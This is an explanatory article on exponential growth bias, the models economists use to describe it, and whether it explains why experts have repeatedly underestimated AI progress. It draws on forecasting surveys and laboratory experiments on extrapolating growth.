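# Exponential growth bias and expert forecasts of AI progress

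## What the bias is and why it is blamed for surprises about AI

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to ignore or underestimate compounding when projecting a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each period. Someone with the bias assumes the quantity grows by a similar amount each period, so their guesses are too low, and the error increases the further ahead they project. Economists have studied whether the bias affects how households save and borrow, and it drew wide attention during the Covid-19 pandemic. More recently, some writers have used it to explain why progress in artificial intelligence keeps surprising people, including experts.

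In September 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser likened people who doubted that AI would keep improving to the commentators who missed the early spread of Covid-19. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, an essay on Substack, credits the same comparison to the philosopher Will MacAskill. It recalls press coverage from early 2020 that said it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. That total was small, but it was doubling quickly. Shumer (2026), who runs an AI start-up, brought the comparison to a much larger audience in *Something big is happening in AI*. He told readers that AI was now where Covid had been in February 2020, at the stage when concern still "seems overblown".

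Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the argument without the virus analogy. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that people "aren't very good at making sense of exponentials" and that the current exponential was fooling them. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the biggest surprise of recent years was how little the public recognised how far along the curve AI already was. In an academic paper, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quote the physicist Albert Bartlett, who called "our inability to understand the exponential function" humanity's greatest shortcoming, and suggest that AI may be another case of it.

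The claim has three parts: AI progress is exponential, experts' forecasts of it are too low, and they are too low because experts, like everyone else, neglect compounding. Evidence for one part does not necessarily support the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and that researchers persistently expect breakthroughs later than they come. Even if this is right, the cause may not be neglect of compounding. A forecaster may understand compounding but still expect growth to slow, a habit called damping when it operates whether or not there is evidence of a slowdown. A forecaster may also start from an outdated figure, or make a sound projection of a trend that then steepens.

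The claim's supporters sometimes describe one of these other causes. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls repeated underestimates of AI "exponential blindness", citing a preprint in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that an apparently exponential trend was really an S-shaped curve about to flatten. But people who fit an S-curve to data have considered compounding and predicted, rightly or wrongly, that it is about to end. Shumer attributes much of the public's complacency to outdated impressions, since most people use free versions of AI products, which he says are more than a year behind the paid ones.

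### Growth by a constant percentage

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period, so it doubles in a fixed time, called the doubling time. If the quantity starts at *A* and the doubling time is *T*, its value after time *t* is *A* × 2^(*t*/*T*). Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. An observer who sees it go from 1 to 2 and expects it to keep adding 1 every six months will forecast it well for a while.

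| Years elapsed | Actual value | Guess that adds 1 each time | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 4 |

After one year the guess is short by a quarter, and after two years by more than two thirds. Amodei applies the same numbers in reverse, noting that something that doubles every six months looks only one-sixteenth complete two years before it arrives. The mistake also makes predicted dates too late. An observer who adds 1 every six months expects the value to reach 16 after seven and a half years, but it takes only two.

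The last column shows the effect of a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 8 to 16, and exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends counting doublings for this reason. If cases of a disease have gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 is three doublings away, or three weeks at the same rate, though it sounds more remote. He suspects that people find exponential growth difficult largely out of habit, because most of daily life is linear. Running a bath for twice as long, for example, uses twice as much water. The difficulty may not be innate. In studies he cites, American kindergarteners and some Amazonian villagers spaced numbers by their ratios, and the American children had switched to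 even spacing by second grade.

For modest growth rates, dividing 72 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time, so a quantity growing 8% a year doubles in about nine years. This rule fails at the speeds common in AI, where it is easier to start from the doubling time. For example, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year.

### What AI forecasters try to predict

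"AI progress" has no unit, so forecasters have to predict a measurable quantity instead. Five kinds are common, and they do not all grow in the same way.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. O'Neill and colleagues estimated that it doubled every five to six months for leading models from 2010 to 2024, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (Moore's law). Revenue is the other clearly open-ended quantity. Amodei said in July 2025 that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, and had reached an annual rate of perhaps $4.5 billion. Neither quantity has a maximum by definition, though the world's finite resources limit both. Five more years of tenfold growth from $4.5 billion would give one company $450 trillion a year, several times the world economy's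 annual output. "Unbounded" here means only that the limit is far enough away to allow many doublings.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually from 0 to 100%. Scores cannot grow exponentially for long, because a score above 50% cannot double. Instead, they tend to follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst proposed for populations in 1845. The curve looks almost exponential at first, is nearly straight in the middle, and flattens towards the maximum. On benchmarks, this flattening is called saturation.

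On a logistic curve, the odds (the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed) grow exponentially even though the score does not. If a model's score starts at 2% and its odds double every period, the scores run roughly 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84 and 91%. A forecaster who saw the first step and kept adding two points would predict 20% for the final period. A forecaster who kept doubling the score would pass 100% at the sixth step. Ignoring compounding and applying it carelessly can therefore produce opposite errors on the same benchmark, depending on where the score stands. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%. That equivalence holds well near the bottom of the scale but becomes inaccurate higher up.

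The ceiling is not always 100%, and it can be hard to spot. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems from the AI evaluation organisation METR, scores the code a model starts with as 0 and the level human experts reached as 1. Models can score above 1, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the highest possible average at about 1.82.

METR also produces the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds on about half the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The horizon at 80% is shorter, so a forecast must state which one it concerns. The measure has no maximum and can in principle keep doubling, though evaluators have to find ever longer tasks and people to time on them. O'Neill and colleagues give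 a doubling time of about seven months and conclude that AI systems are becoming more than three times as capable each year, though they add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world work. At that rate, the length of the tasks does more than triple each year, but whether a model that handles tasks three times as long is three times as capable depends on how capability is defined.

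Milestone dates are a different case, because a date does not grow. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers about when AI would produce a novel that sells in large numbers or defeat the top human players of a given video game, and when machines would be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks. If a milestone corresponds to some level on an exponential curve, a person who neglects compounding will predict too late a date. But often nobody knows the level or even the curve, and then a wrong date reveals little about how the forecaster handles growth. Forecast dates also depend on how the milestone is defined. The survey that Epoch AI analysed defined "high-level machine intelligence" more strictly, as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

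### Whose forecasts, and how to score them

The word "expert" covers several groups with different knowledge and incentives. AI researchers, whom surveys usually find through their publications, know how the systems work, but few forecast for a living. Domain experts such as biologists or economists know the field that AI is entering. Superforecasters are usually generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Company leaders see unreleased models and internal sales figures, but they also need to sell products and persuade investors.

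Writers often treat these groups as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, supports its statement about experts in 2021 with a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran among professional forecasters, who need not know much about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast records the views of computer scientists, economists and technologists separately from those of superforecasters and the general public. Other samples are largely self-selected. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed came to it mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Such samples can show how well people who already expect fast progress forecast it, but they are a poor guide to what the profession as a whole believes.

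A careful forecaster gives a range of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. For a group, analysts usually take the median of the members' medians. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that a date given with 50% confidence is as likely to prove too early as too late. Todd points out, however, that *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, presents the course of events its authors considered most likely, which comes earlier than their median.

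A forecasting question is resolved when the actual outcome settles it, which does not always happen. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions. The company dropped the category that April, and the question was never resolved.

Once a question has resolved, the outcome can be placed at a percentile in the forecaster's range. If a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 40% and gives a 10% chance to anything above 60%, a result of 60% falls at the 90th percentile. One such result does not prove an error, since a well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes at or above the 90th percentile a tenth of the time. Bias would appear over many questions, as outcomes that land above the median much more than half the time. This is harder to test in AI because a single strong model can raise scores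 on half a dozen benchmarks in the same month, so ten questions that resolve in one good year provide far less evidence than ten independent ones.

When a quantity grows exponentially, the size of a forecasting error is clearest as a ratio or a delay. If the forecast was 50 and the outcome was 100, the forecast was one doubling too low. If the doubling time is six months, the forecast was six months behind, which sounds much less serious than "wrong by half".

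### The opposite error

People who have learned about exponential growth bias may overcorrect by over-extrapolating, which means forecasting that a trend will continue or steepen more than it does. They can dismiss anyone who forecasts a slowdown as biased, even when the forecast is right. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) accuses several prominent writers of something close to this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that technological progress "follows an exponential curve", and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman at times seems to treat exponential growth as a property of technology itself, and therefore beyond doubt.

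The Covid comparison is open to a similar complaint. The technology commentator John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, replied to Shumer that infections followed a logistic curve, because the virus could not infect more people than there are. The commentators of February 2020 were still wrong, since growth was exponential at the time, but Coogan's point affects how far the lesson of Covid applies to AI. Epidemiologists know why cases multiply and can estimate how many people are left to infect. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, admits that AI forecasters are in a much worse position, because they know what data centres cost but cannot fully explain why models improve so regularly with more compute and data, or say whether that will last. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* also concedes that the case for continued exponential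 growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid.

Naam (2026) raises a separate problem in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that projections of benchmark performance greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research, where the work is messier and success is harder to judge. If he is right, a forecaster could project the benchmark correctly and still mislead by treating it as a measure of what AI can do in real research.

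For trends that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which gives a median estimate of seven more years. Under the simplest version of the rule, the chance that a trend *n* years old survives another *m* years is *n*/(*n* + *m*). The chance that AI scaling lasts two more years is therefore 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that it breaks sooner. The rule is crude, and Alexander doubts whether its assumptions mean much for AI. Amodei independently arrived at a similar figure. In the same interview where he said that the exponential was fooling people, he put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25%. He added that he always assumed his own company's revenue growth was about to slow.

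## Models of the bias and the forecasting errors each predicts

A forecaster who ignores compounding and one who expects growth to slow can arrive at the same low number. Writing down what each would forecast at every horizon helps tell them apart. Economists have two main formulas for exponential growth bias. Both imply that people underestimate steadily growing quantities, but their predictions differ for short horizons, falling quantities and growth that comes in bursts.

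### Stango and Zinman's slower exponential

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, describe the bias as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions when judging them by intuition. Their formula does not produce a straight line, though. As Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2017) set it out in *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias*, a person who sees an amount *A* growing at rate *i* per period expects it, after *t* periods, to reach

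*A* × (1 + *i*)^((1 − *θ*)*t*)

Here *θ* measures the bias. At 0 the forecast is correct, and at 1 the person expects no growth. For values in between, the person still expects exponential growth, but with a doubling time that is too long by a factor of 1/(1 − *θ*). Stango and Zinman estimated a median *θ* of 0.2, at which something that doubles every 12 months seems to double every 15. After six true doublings, a person with this bias expects about 28 times the starting value instead of 64 times.

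A weakness of *θ* is that it reflects anything that makes people behave as if growth were slower. Königsheim and colleagues estimated it from choices between money in one month and more money in seven months, and the estimate fell by half once they allowed for people's attitudes to risk. A low forecast of AI progress might also come from a belief about the technology rather than poor arithmetic, but *θ* would be above zero in either case.

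Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, raise several objections to formulas of this type, which go back to a 1975 paper by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. One is that the formulas predict errors after a single period, before any compounding. When Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans what $100 would be worth after one period at 4%, about three quarters correctly answered $104. With a *θ* of 0.2, the formula gives $103.19. They also object that no value of *θ* yields simple interest, which adds the same amount every period, although about a third of their subjects appeared to reason that way.

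Stango and Zinman had also written a more general model, which includes both their own formula and Levy and Tasoff's as special cases. Levy and Tasoff consider it too permissive because it could count someone who cannot add as having exponential growth bias. This matters in practice, since a third of the answers to their questions about accounts with regular deposits were smaller than the deposits alone.

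### Levy and Tasoff's growth on growth

Levy and Tasoff's own definition isolates compounding from other mistakes. If a quantity grows at rate *i* in one period and *j* in the next, it multiplies by

(1 + *i*)(1 + *j*) = 1 + *i* + *j* + *ij*

The last term is growth on earlier growth, and people with the bias give terms like it too little weight. For two doublings, *i* and *j* are both 1, so the correct growth factor is 4, but someone who drops the last term gets 3.

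Their formula has one parameter, *α*, which measures accuracy. The perceived multiple is the product of (1 + *αi*) over all the periods, plus the sum of (1 − *α*)*i* over the same periods. At a constant rate for *n* periods, this becomes

(1 + *αi*)^*n* + (1 − *α*)*in*

The product compounds growth at the reduced rate *αi*, and the sum adds the rest of the growth each period without compounding it. An *α* of 1 gives the correct answer, and an *α* of 0 gives simple interest. After one period the formula gives 1 + *i* for any *α*, so even the most biased person makes no error. Over two periods the growth-on-growth term has a weight of *α*², so an *α* of 0.5 keeps only a quarter of it.

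Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, restate this model as a weighted average of the correct forecast and the straight-line one. The two versions agree when *α* is 0 or 1 but not in between. With *α* at 0.5, the forecast for six doublings is about 14 times the starting value in Levy and Tasoff's equation and about 36 times in the weighted average. The weighted average is never too low by more than a factor of 1/*α*, whereas the original equation's forecast falls further behind without limit as growth continues. Anyone who estimates *α* from forecasts therefore has to specify which version they used.

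The growth-on-growth term also explains an error that makes forecasts too high. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, because *ij* is negative, but a person who ignores that term expects to break even. Levy and Tasoff tested this with an asset whose gains and losses cancelled exactly, although its average percentage change was positive. About 58% of subjects expected it to gain value and 22% expected it to lose value. Someone who compounds correctly can still make this mistake. Suppose a company's revenue grows 60% and 0% in alternate years. An analyst who averages this to 30% a year and then compounds it will forecast a 13.8-fold rise over ten years, when the actual rise is 10.5-fold.

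### Neglect of compounding compared with damping

The table below uses a quantity that doubles every period. The damping forecaster compounds correctly but assumes half the true logarithmic growth rate, and so expects each doubling to take two periods.

| Periods ahead | Truth | Full neglect (*α* = 0) | Partial neglect (*α* = 0.5) | Damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
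| 6 | 64 | 7 | 14.4 | 8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 13 | 136 | 64 |

At six periods, full neglect gives 7 and damping gives 8, and nobody could tell from either number alone which error produced it. The damping column is exactly what Stango and Zinman's formula gives when *θ* is 0.5. A researcher who fitted that formula to the damping forecaster's answers would find a severe bias even though the forecaster's arithmetic was correct. If growth had slowed by half, the forecast of 8 would have been correct.

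One-period forecasts can distinguish full neglect from damping, since full neglect gives the right answer there and damping does not, but they cannot distinguish full neglect from an expectation that growth will slow gradually. Starting from 1, someone who expects the growth rate to fall from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and 17% will forecast 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the same as full neglect at every step. Separating the two requires knowing what growth rates the forecaster assumed. If the forecaster wrote "it keeps doubling" and answered 7, the error is neglect of compounding. If the forecaster wrote down falling growth rates, 7 follows correctly from them, and the disagreement is over whether growth will slow that way.

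Repeated surprise, the evidence that writers on AI cite most often, also does not show which error forecasters are making. Suppose both forecasters revise their estimate for period 6 as each new value comes in. The one who neglects compounding starts at 7 and moves to 12, 20, 32, 48 and finally 64. The damping forecaster starts at 8 and moves to 11, 16, 23, 32 and 45. Both revise upwards every time, so experts who have had to raise their forecasts year after year might be making either error.

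Even someone who compounds correctly and expects no slowdown can underestimate a total made up of several trends by applying a single growth rate to it. In an example from Levy and Tasoff, a person has $100 in an account that pays 12% and $1,000 in one that pays 1%. The whole portfolio grows 2% in the first period, and a fully biased person treats it as one account that always pays 2% simple interest. Its growth rate actually rises towards 12% as the smaller account becomes a larger share of the total. After 30 periods the portfolio is worth about $4,340, while simple interest at 2% gives $1,760 and compounding at 2% gives about $1,990. Most of the shortfall in this example therefore comes from treating two trends as one. A forecast of total computing power or revenue could be too low for the same reason if a small part of the total is growing much faster than the rest.

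### Falling quantities

People who ignore growth on growth underestimate the future value of a shrinking quantity too, because two negative rates multiply to a positive number. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing falls 20% a year. After three years, 51.2% of the original price remains. Someone who subtracts 20% of the original price every year expects 40% to remain, and expects computing to be free after five years. An earlier draft of *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2012) gives the milder example of an asset that loses 10% of its value a year for five years. The asset keeps 59% of its value, but a fully biased person expects it to keep 50%.

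A person who neglects compounding guesses too low for both a rising quantity and a falling price, but for the price, that means overestimating progress. Damping has the opposite effect. Halving the logarithmic rate of decline gives a predicted price after three years of 0.72 of the original, which is too high.

Stango and Zinman disagree with Levy and Tasoff about how the bias affects estimates of exponential decline. In *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (2007), Stango and Zinman wrote that people underestimate "the growth or decline of exponential series", and their formula implies that a biased person expects too small a fall. Levy and Tasoff's account implies that a biased person expects too large a fall. On Levy and Tasoff's three questions about shrinking assets, twice as many subjects put the final value too low as put it too high. This supports their account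 as a description of the typical person, though a sizeable minority made the opposite error.

The error from neglecting compounding also depends on whether the question asks about a quantity or its inverse. A price that falls 20% a year is the same trend as computing per dollar that rises 25% a year. The person who neglects compounding forecasts that computing per dollar will rise to 1.75 times its starting level after three years, when the true figure is 1.95. That forecast implies a price of 0.57 times its starting level, but the same person forecasts 0.4 when asked about the price directly. The damping forecaster's answers imply a price of 0.72 in both cases, because halving a logarithmic rate has the same effect on a quantity and on its inverse.

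### Scores with a ceiling

Benchmark scores tend to follow a logistic curve, so a forecaster can compound the odds of success and convert the result back into a score. Suppose the odds double every year. A model that scores 10% solves one task for every nine it fails. After three years, the ratio is eight solved for every nine failed, a score of 47%. The table compares this forecast with those of a forecaster who adds the first year's gain in each later year and one who assumes the logarithm of the odds grows half as fast.

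| Score now | After one year | After three years | Straight line | Damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 35% | 24% |
| 30% | 46% | 77% | 78% | 55% |
| 80% | 89% | 97% | 107% | 92% |

The straight-line forecast is much too low from a starting score of 10%, almost exactly right from 30%, and impossible from 80%. The damping forecast is too low from all three. Forecasters who think in straight lines could therefore look pessimistic on hard new benchmarks and well calibrated on moderately difficult ones while using the same method for both.

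This assumes that the odds grow at a steady rate and that the ceiling is known. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions have faulty answer keys, the real ceiling may be nearer 90%. A model at 80% would then have only ten points left to gain, and three doublings of its odds, measured against that ceiling, would take it to 89%. A forecaster who believed the ceiling was 100% would forecast 97%, an overestimate unrelated to how people handle compounding.

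### Signs of the bias in a forecasting record

If neglect of compounding causes a set of low forecasts, the error should grow with the horizon at an increasing rate. In the example of the quantity that doubles every period, a forecast that fully neglects compounding is correct after one period, one doubling too low after three, 3.2 too low after six and 8.3 too low after twelve. Steady damping adds half a doubling of error each period, so the corresponding errors are 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 6 doublings. A forecast that compounds correctly from an outdated figure is too low by the same number of doublings at every horizon. Longer-range forecasts that are worse than short-range ones are therefore only weak evidence of the bias. A record that is accurate for the next period and then deteriorates faster and faster is better evidence, although gradual damping can produce it too.

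When the endpoints of a range are known, the error should change from underestimation to overestimation, because a straight line between two points on an exponential curve lies above the curve. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a similar pattern. People asked to estimate coronavirus cases for each of the previous five days guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. A person who correctly expects a quantity to grow from 1 to 64 in six periods, but imagines it rising by the same amount each period, will expect about 32 at the halfway point. If the growth is exponential, the actual figure will be 8, and the person may conclude that progress has stalled.

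The error should also shrink when growth is stated as a doubling time. Someone who expects growth to slow has no reason to change that view when "26% a day" is restated as "doubles every three days", and Stango and Zinman's formula gives the same forecast for both. Yet when Schonger and Sele described the same imaginary epidemic in these two ways, the median forecast for 30 days ahead was 15,000 cases with the percentage and 256,000 with the doubling time. The correct answer was about a million. Fitting those medians requires lowering Stango and Zinman's *θ* from about 0.6 to 0.2, or raising Levy and Tasoff's *α* from about 0.3 to 0.74, so neither model explains the improvement with a fixed parameter.

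The likely reason is that doublings are easy to work through one at a time. Levy and Tasoff note that a person who broke a problem into single periods would make no mistake, though few of their subjects seem to have done this even where it would have been simple. For people who don't work step by step, the length of the period matters more than the word "doubling", and they underestimate growth more when the period is shorter. A British payday lender advertised its loans at "1 percent per day", which sounds like 365% a year but multiplies an unpaid debt by almost 38. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 10.8-fold in two years. A person who uses simple interest will estimate 5.6-fold if told the yearly growth rate, 4.4-fold if told the doubling time and 3.5-fold if told the monthly rate.

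Errors that change direction from one quantity to another would be the best evidence that forecasters neglect compounding rather than damp trends. People who neglect compounding should predict too little growth in open-ended quantities such as training compute, too steep a fall in prices, and scores that are too high on benchmarks already near their ceiling. People who damp trends should predict too little change in all three. The reversal near the ceiling will be hard to detect, since any competent forecaster knows that a score cannot exceed 100% and will forecast 98% or 99%, only a point or two above the truth. Price forecasts have no such limit until they reach zero, so they offer a cleaner test, provided that forecasters were asked for the price itself and not for the amount of computing a dollar will buy.

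## Laboratory experiments on projecting growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people project growth, mostly by showing them a rising series and asking them to predict later values. The experimenter decides how the series continues, so a low answer is an error by definition, but a low forecast of AI progress may turn out to be correct.

### Continuing a series of numbers

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people successive values of a pollution index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to extend the series. Each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before. In a review of the bias for legal scholars, Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value and two thirds gave less than a tenth.

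Seeing more data points did not improve students' projections of exponential growth in Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). The 128 participants, psychology students at Leiden, each answered 16 problems, with 20 seconds for each. Wagenaar and Timmers told them to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited". For a series that rose from 3 to 148, some students saw three numbers (3, 20 and 148), and others saw five or seven. Those who saw more numbers gave lower answers, as the table shows for this series. The typical answers in the table come from curves that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to their results.

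| Numbers shown | Typical answer | Simplest polynomial | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 737 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 2,625 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 4,035 | 8,100 |

The polynomial column tests a proposal by the psychologist Gregory Jones. He thought people extend a series along the simplest polynomial through its points, a curve built only from powers of time, such as squares and cubes. More points allow higher powers, so people who see more numbers should give higher answers. His proposal fits the answers of the students who saw three numbers but not those of the others. Wagenaar and Timmers thought people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together.

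The typical answers were lower than students would have given by ignoring compounding completely. Students who saw five numbers typically answered 440 for four steps ahead. Repeatedly adding the last rise, 93, would have given 520, and simple interest at the series' true growth rate, which is full neglect in Levy and Tasoff's model, would have given about 1,165. The answers also depended very little on how fast the series grew. Students who saw five numbers typically answered with about three times the last number when the series grew 2.7-fold per step, and 3.5 times when it grew fivefold. The correct multiples were 55 and 600. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that fewer data points made students more willing to write down large numbers but no more sensitive to growth.

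Extending the series one year at a time did not help either. In earlier experiments that Wagenaar and Timmers describe, people who did this applied the same multiplier at each step, and it was too small. By contrast, most of Levy and Tasoff's subjects made no error over a single period. But Levy and Tasoff told their subjects the growth rate, while Wagenaar's subjects had to infer it from the numbers. Someone may therefore compound a known rate correctly and still misjudge a rate they have to infer from a series.

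People also misjudge exponential growth when it is shown without numbers. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in their pond-and-duckweed experiments, published in 1979, and found that seeing more stages of the growth made people's projections worse, as it had with numerical series. People did much better with falling series. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 paper by Timmers and Wagenaar, about a quarter of subjects met the standard for a correct answer when the series was shown as numbers.

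Psychologists agreed more about the underestimation than about its cause. Jones (1984) argued in *Perception of inflation* that his polynomial account also explained people's estimates of future prices better than a misjudged exponential. Keren, who had collected those estimates, replied that the underestimation was well documented but the mental computation behind it was less clear. A more recent experiment with graphs gives Jones some support. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves, as if they sometimes mistook them for quadratic ones.

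### A challenge to the early evidence

*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reviews a seminal study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth. Hamann judged the study "seriously flawed" and noted that researchers were citing it more and more. He presents the case as a reminder of how readily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics.

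These tasks are easy to score wrongly. In their 1978 experiment, Wagenaar and Timmers showed some students five numbers and asked for the value "after another" five years. If the numbers are one year apart, the correct answer is about 22,000. Wagenaar and Timmers took 8,100 as correct, which is the value four steps after the last number. Their figure is right only if the five numbers span five years, so that another five years is four more steps. One step changes the correct answer by a factor of 2.7.

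An ambiguity of that size could undermine some of the early claims but not all of them. If the 1975 standard had been one step too far ahead, an answer just under half of it would have been about a third too high, so the claim that 90% of people guessed less than half the true value would not hold. But the two thirds of participants who answered below a tenth of the standard would still have guessed less than 27% of the true value. In the 1978 experiment, the students who saw five numbers were typically too low by a factor of 18 under the more lenient reading.

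The evidence for the bias no longer depends on any one early study. Later researchers used different tasks, told people the growth rate and paid them for accuracy, and still found that people underestimate growth. Their results suggest, though, that the typical error is smaller than the one Wagenaar's students made in 20 seconds.

### Paying people to be accurate

Levy and Tasoff ran their test online with 569 members of a panel that represents US households. One question asked what fixed sum would equal the value of $100 after it grew at 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while simple interest gives $300. Answers within 10% of the correct value earned 80 cents, less accurate answers earned less, and answers off by more than 50% earned nothing. Subjects had a week to respond and could have used a calculator or asked a friend.

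Levy and Tasoff used ten such questions to estimate each person's *α*, the measure of accuracy in their model. A third of subjects had an *α* of zero, meaning that they ignored compounding completely, and only 4% were fully accurate. The median was 0.53, which corresponds to an answer of about $375 to the question about $100. Levy and Tasoff warn that the individual estimates contain considerable measurement error. The evidence was also weaker on questions for which their model predicts answers that are too high. The average error on those questions was in the predicted direction, but the median error was zero.

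Small departures from full accuracy hardly matter when growth is slow. Someone with an *α* of 0.9 would underestimate the result of 20 periods of 5% growth by only about 5%. The same person would underestimate a debt growing 1% a day by about 30% after a year, and a quantity that doubles six times by about a quarter. A forecaster who is nearly free of the bias can therefore still make sizeable errors about a fast-growing quantity.

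Königsheim and colleagues had subjects choose between sooner and later payments. In some choices subjects saw the later sum, and in others they saw only the monthly interest rate that produced it. People who compound correctly should choose the same way in both cases, but 46% of subjects demanded a higher rate to wait with only the rate shown. Some of them may just have chosen inconsistently, but the average rate across all subjects was also higher when they saw only the rate.

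Levy and Tasoff later found that people overestimate their ability to deal with exponential growth. Their subjects were willing to pay an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, even though it did not improve their performance. Königsheim and colleagues see this overconfidence as one reason the market has not corrected exponential growth bias.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) distinguishes arithmetic problems from conceptual ones. A person who knows that growth multiplies but cannot work out 1.1 to the twentieth power has an arithmetic problem, which a calculator solves. A calculator is much less use to someone with a conceptual problem, such as thinking that 20 periods of 10% growth add up to 20 times 10%. Participants strongly overestimated their accuracy, and the amount they would pay for help with arithmetic had little to do with how much it would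 benefit them. Cordes and colleagues infer that people do not really understand which kind of problem causes their errors.

### Growth with random shocks

In the experiments described so far, growth was steady or followed a known pattern. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) tested random growth. Participants considered an asset that started at 10,000 and was equally likely to gain 70% or lose 60% in each period. They bet on its value after 12 periods by choosing one of five ranges, and won €20 if a simulated result fell inside the range they chose.

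The most popular choice was the middle range, from 12,800 to 19,200, which 43% of participants chose. Only 6% chose the lowest range, up to 6,400, although the asset had an 80% chance of ending there. The best choice was worth €16 on average, and participants' choices were worth about €2.

One gain and one loss together multiply the asset's value by 1.7 × 0.4, or 0.68. Six of each leave about 989, which is the median outcome. The mean is about 18,000 because a few lucky paths end with enormous values, such as 5.8 million after 12 gains in a row. Most participants seem to have mistaken the mean for a typical result, but they may instead have added the average gain, 5% of the original value, 12 times. That gives 16,000, which is in the same popular range, so their answers to this bet alone don't show which mistake they made.

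In a different task, Ensthaler and colleagues then asked 127 students at the Technical University of Berlin to name the most likely final price of an asset that starts at 100. For these assets the most likely price is also the median. The table compares the correct answer for each of the four assets with the answer someone would give by treating all growth as additive.

| Equally likely changes per period | Correct answer after 12 periods | Answer that ignores compounding |
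|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 10 | 160 |
| +40% or −30% | 89 | 160 |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 179 | 160 |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 |

Ignoring compounding makes the forecast too high for the two assets that can lose value and too low for the two that cannot. People's answers followed this pattern, and in treatments with large swings about 90% of participants overestimated the median. People therefore underestimate steady growth but can overestimate volatile growth. Participants also generally underestimated the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes. A forecaster who makes that mistake will too often see outcomes fall above or below the predicted range.

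### Damping trends on a graph

AI forecasters usually see a trend on a chart. When people extend a plotted series by eye, they tend to damp it, forecasting too little growth for rising series and too little decline for falling ones. If they were neglecting compounding, their forecasts for falling series would be too low, which was the more common error in Levy and Tasoff's experiment. It therefore seems that people tend to neglect compounding when they know the growth rate, but damp the trend when they have to judge it by eye.

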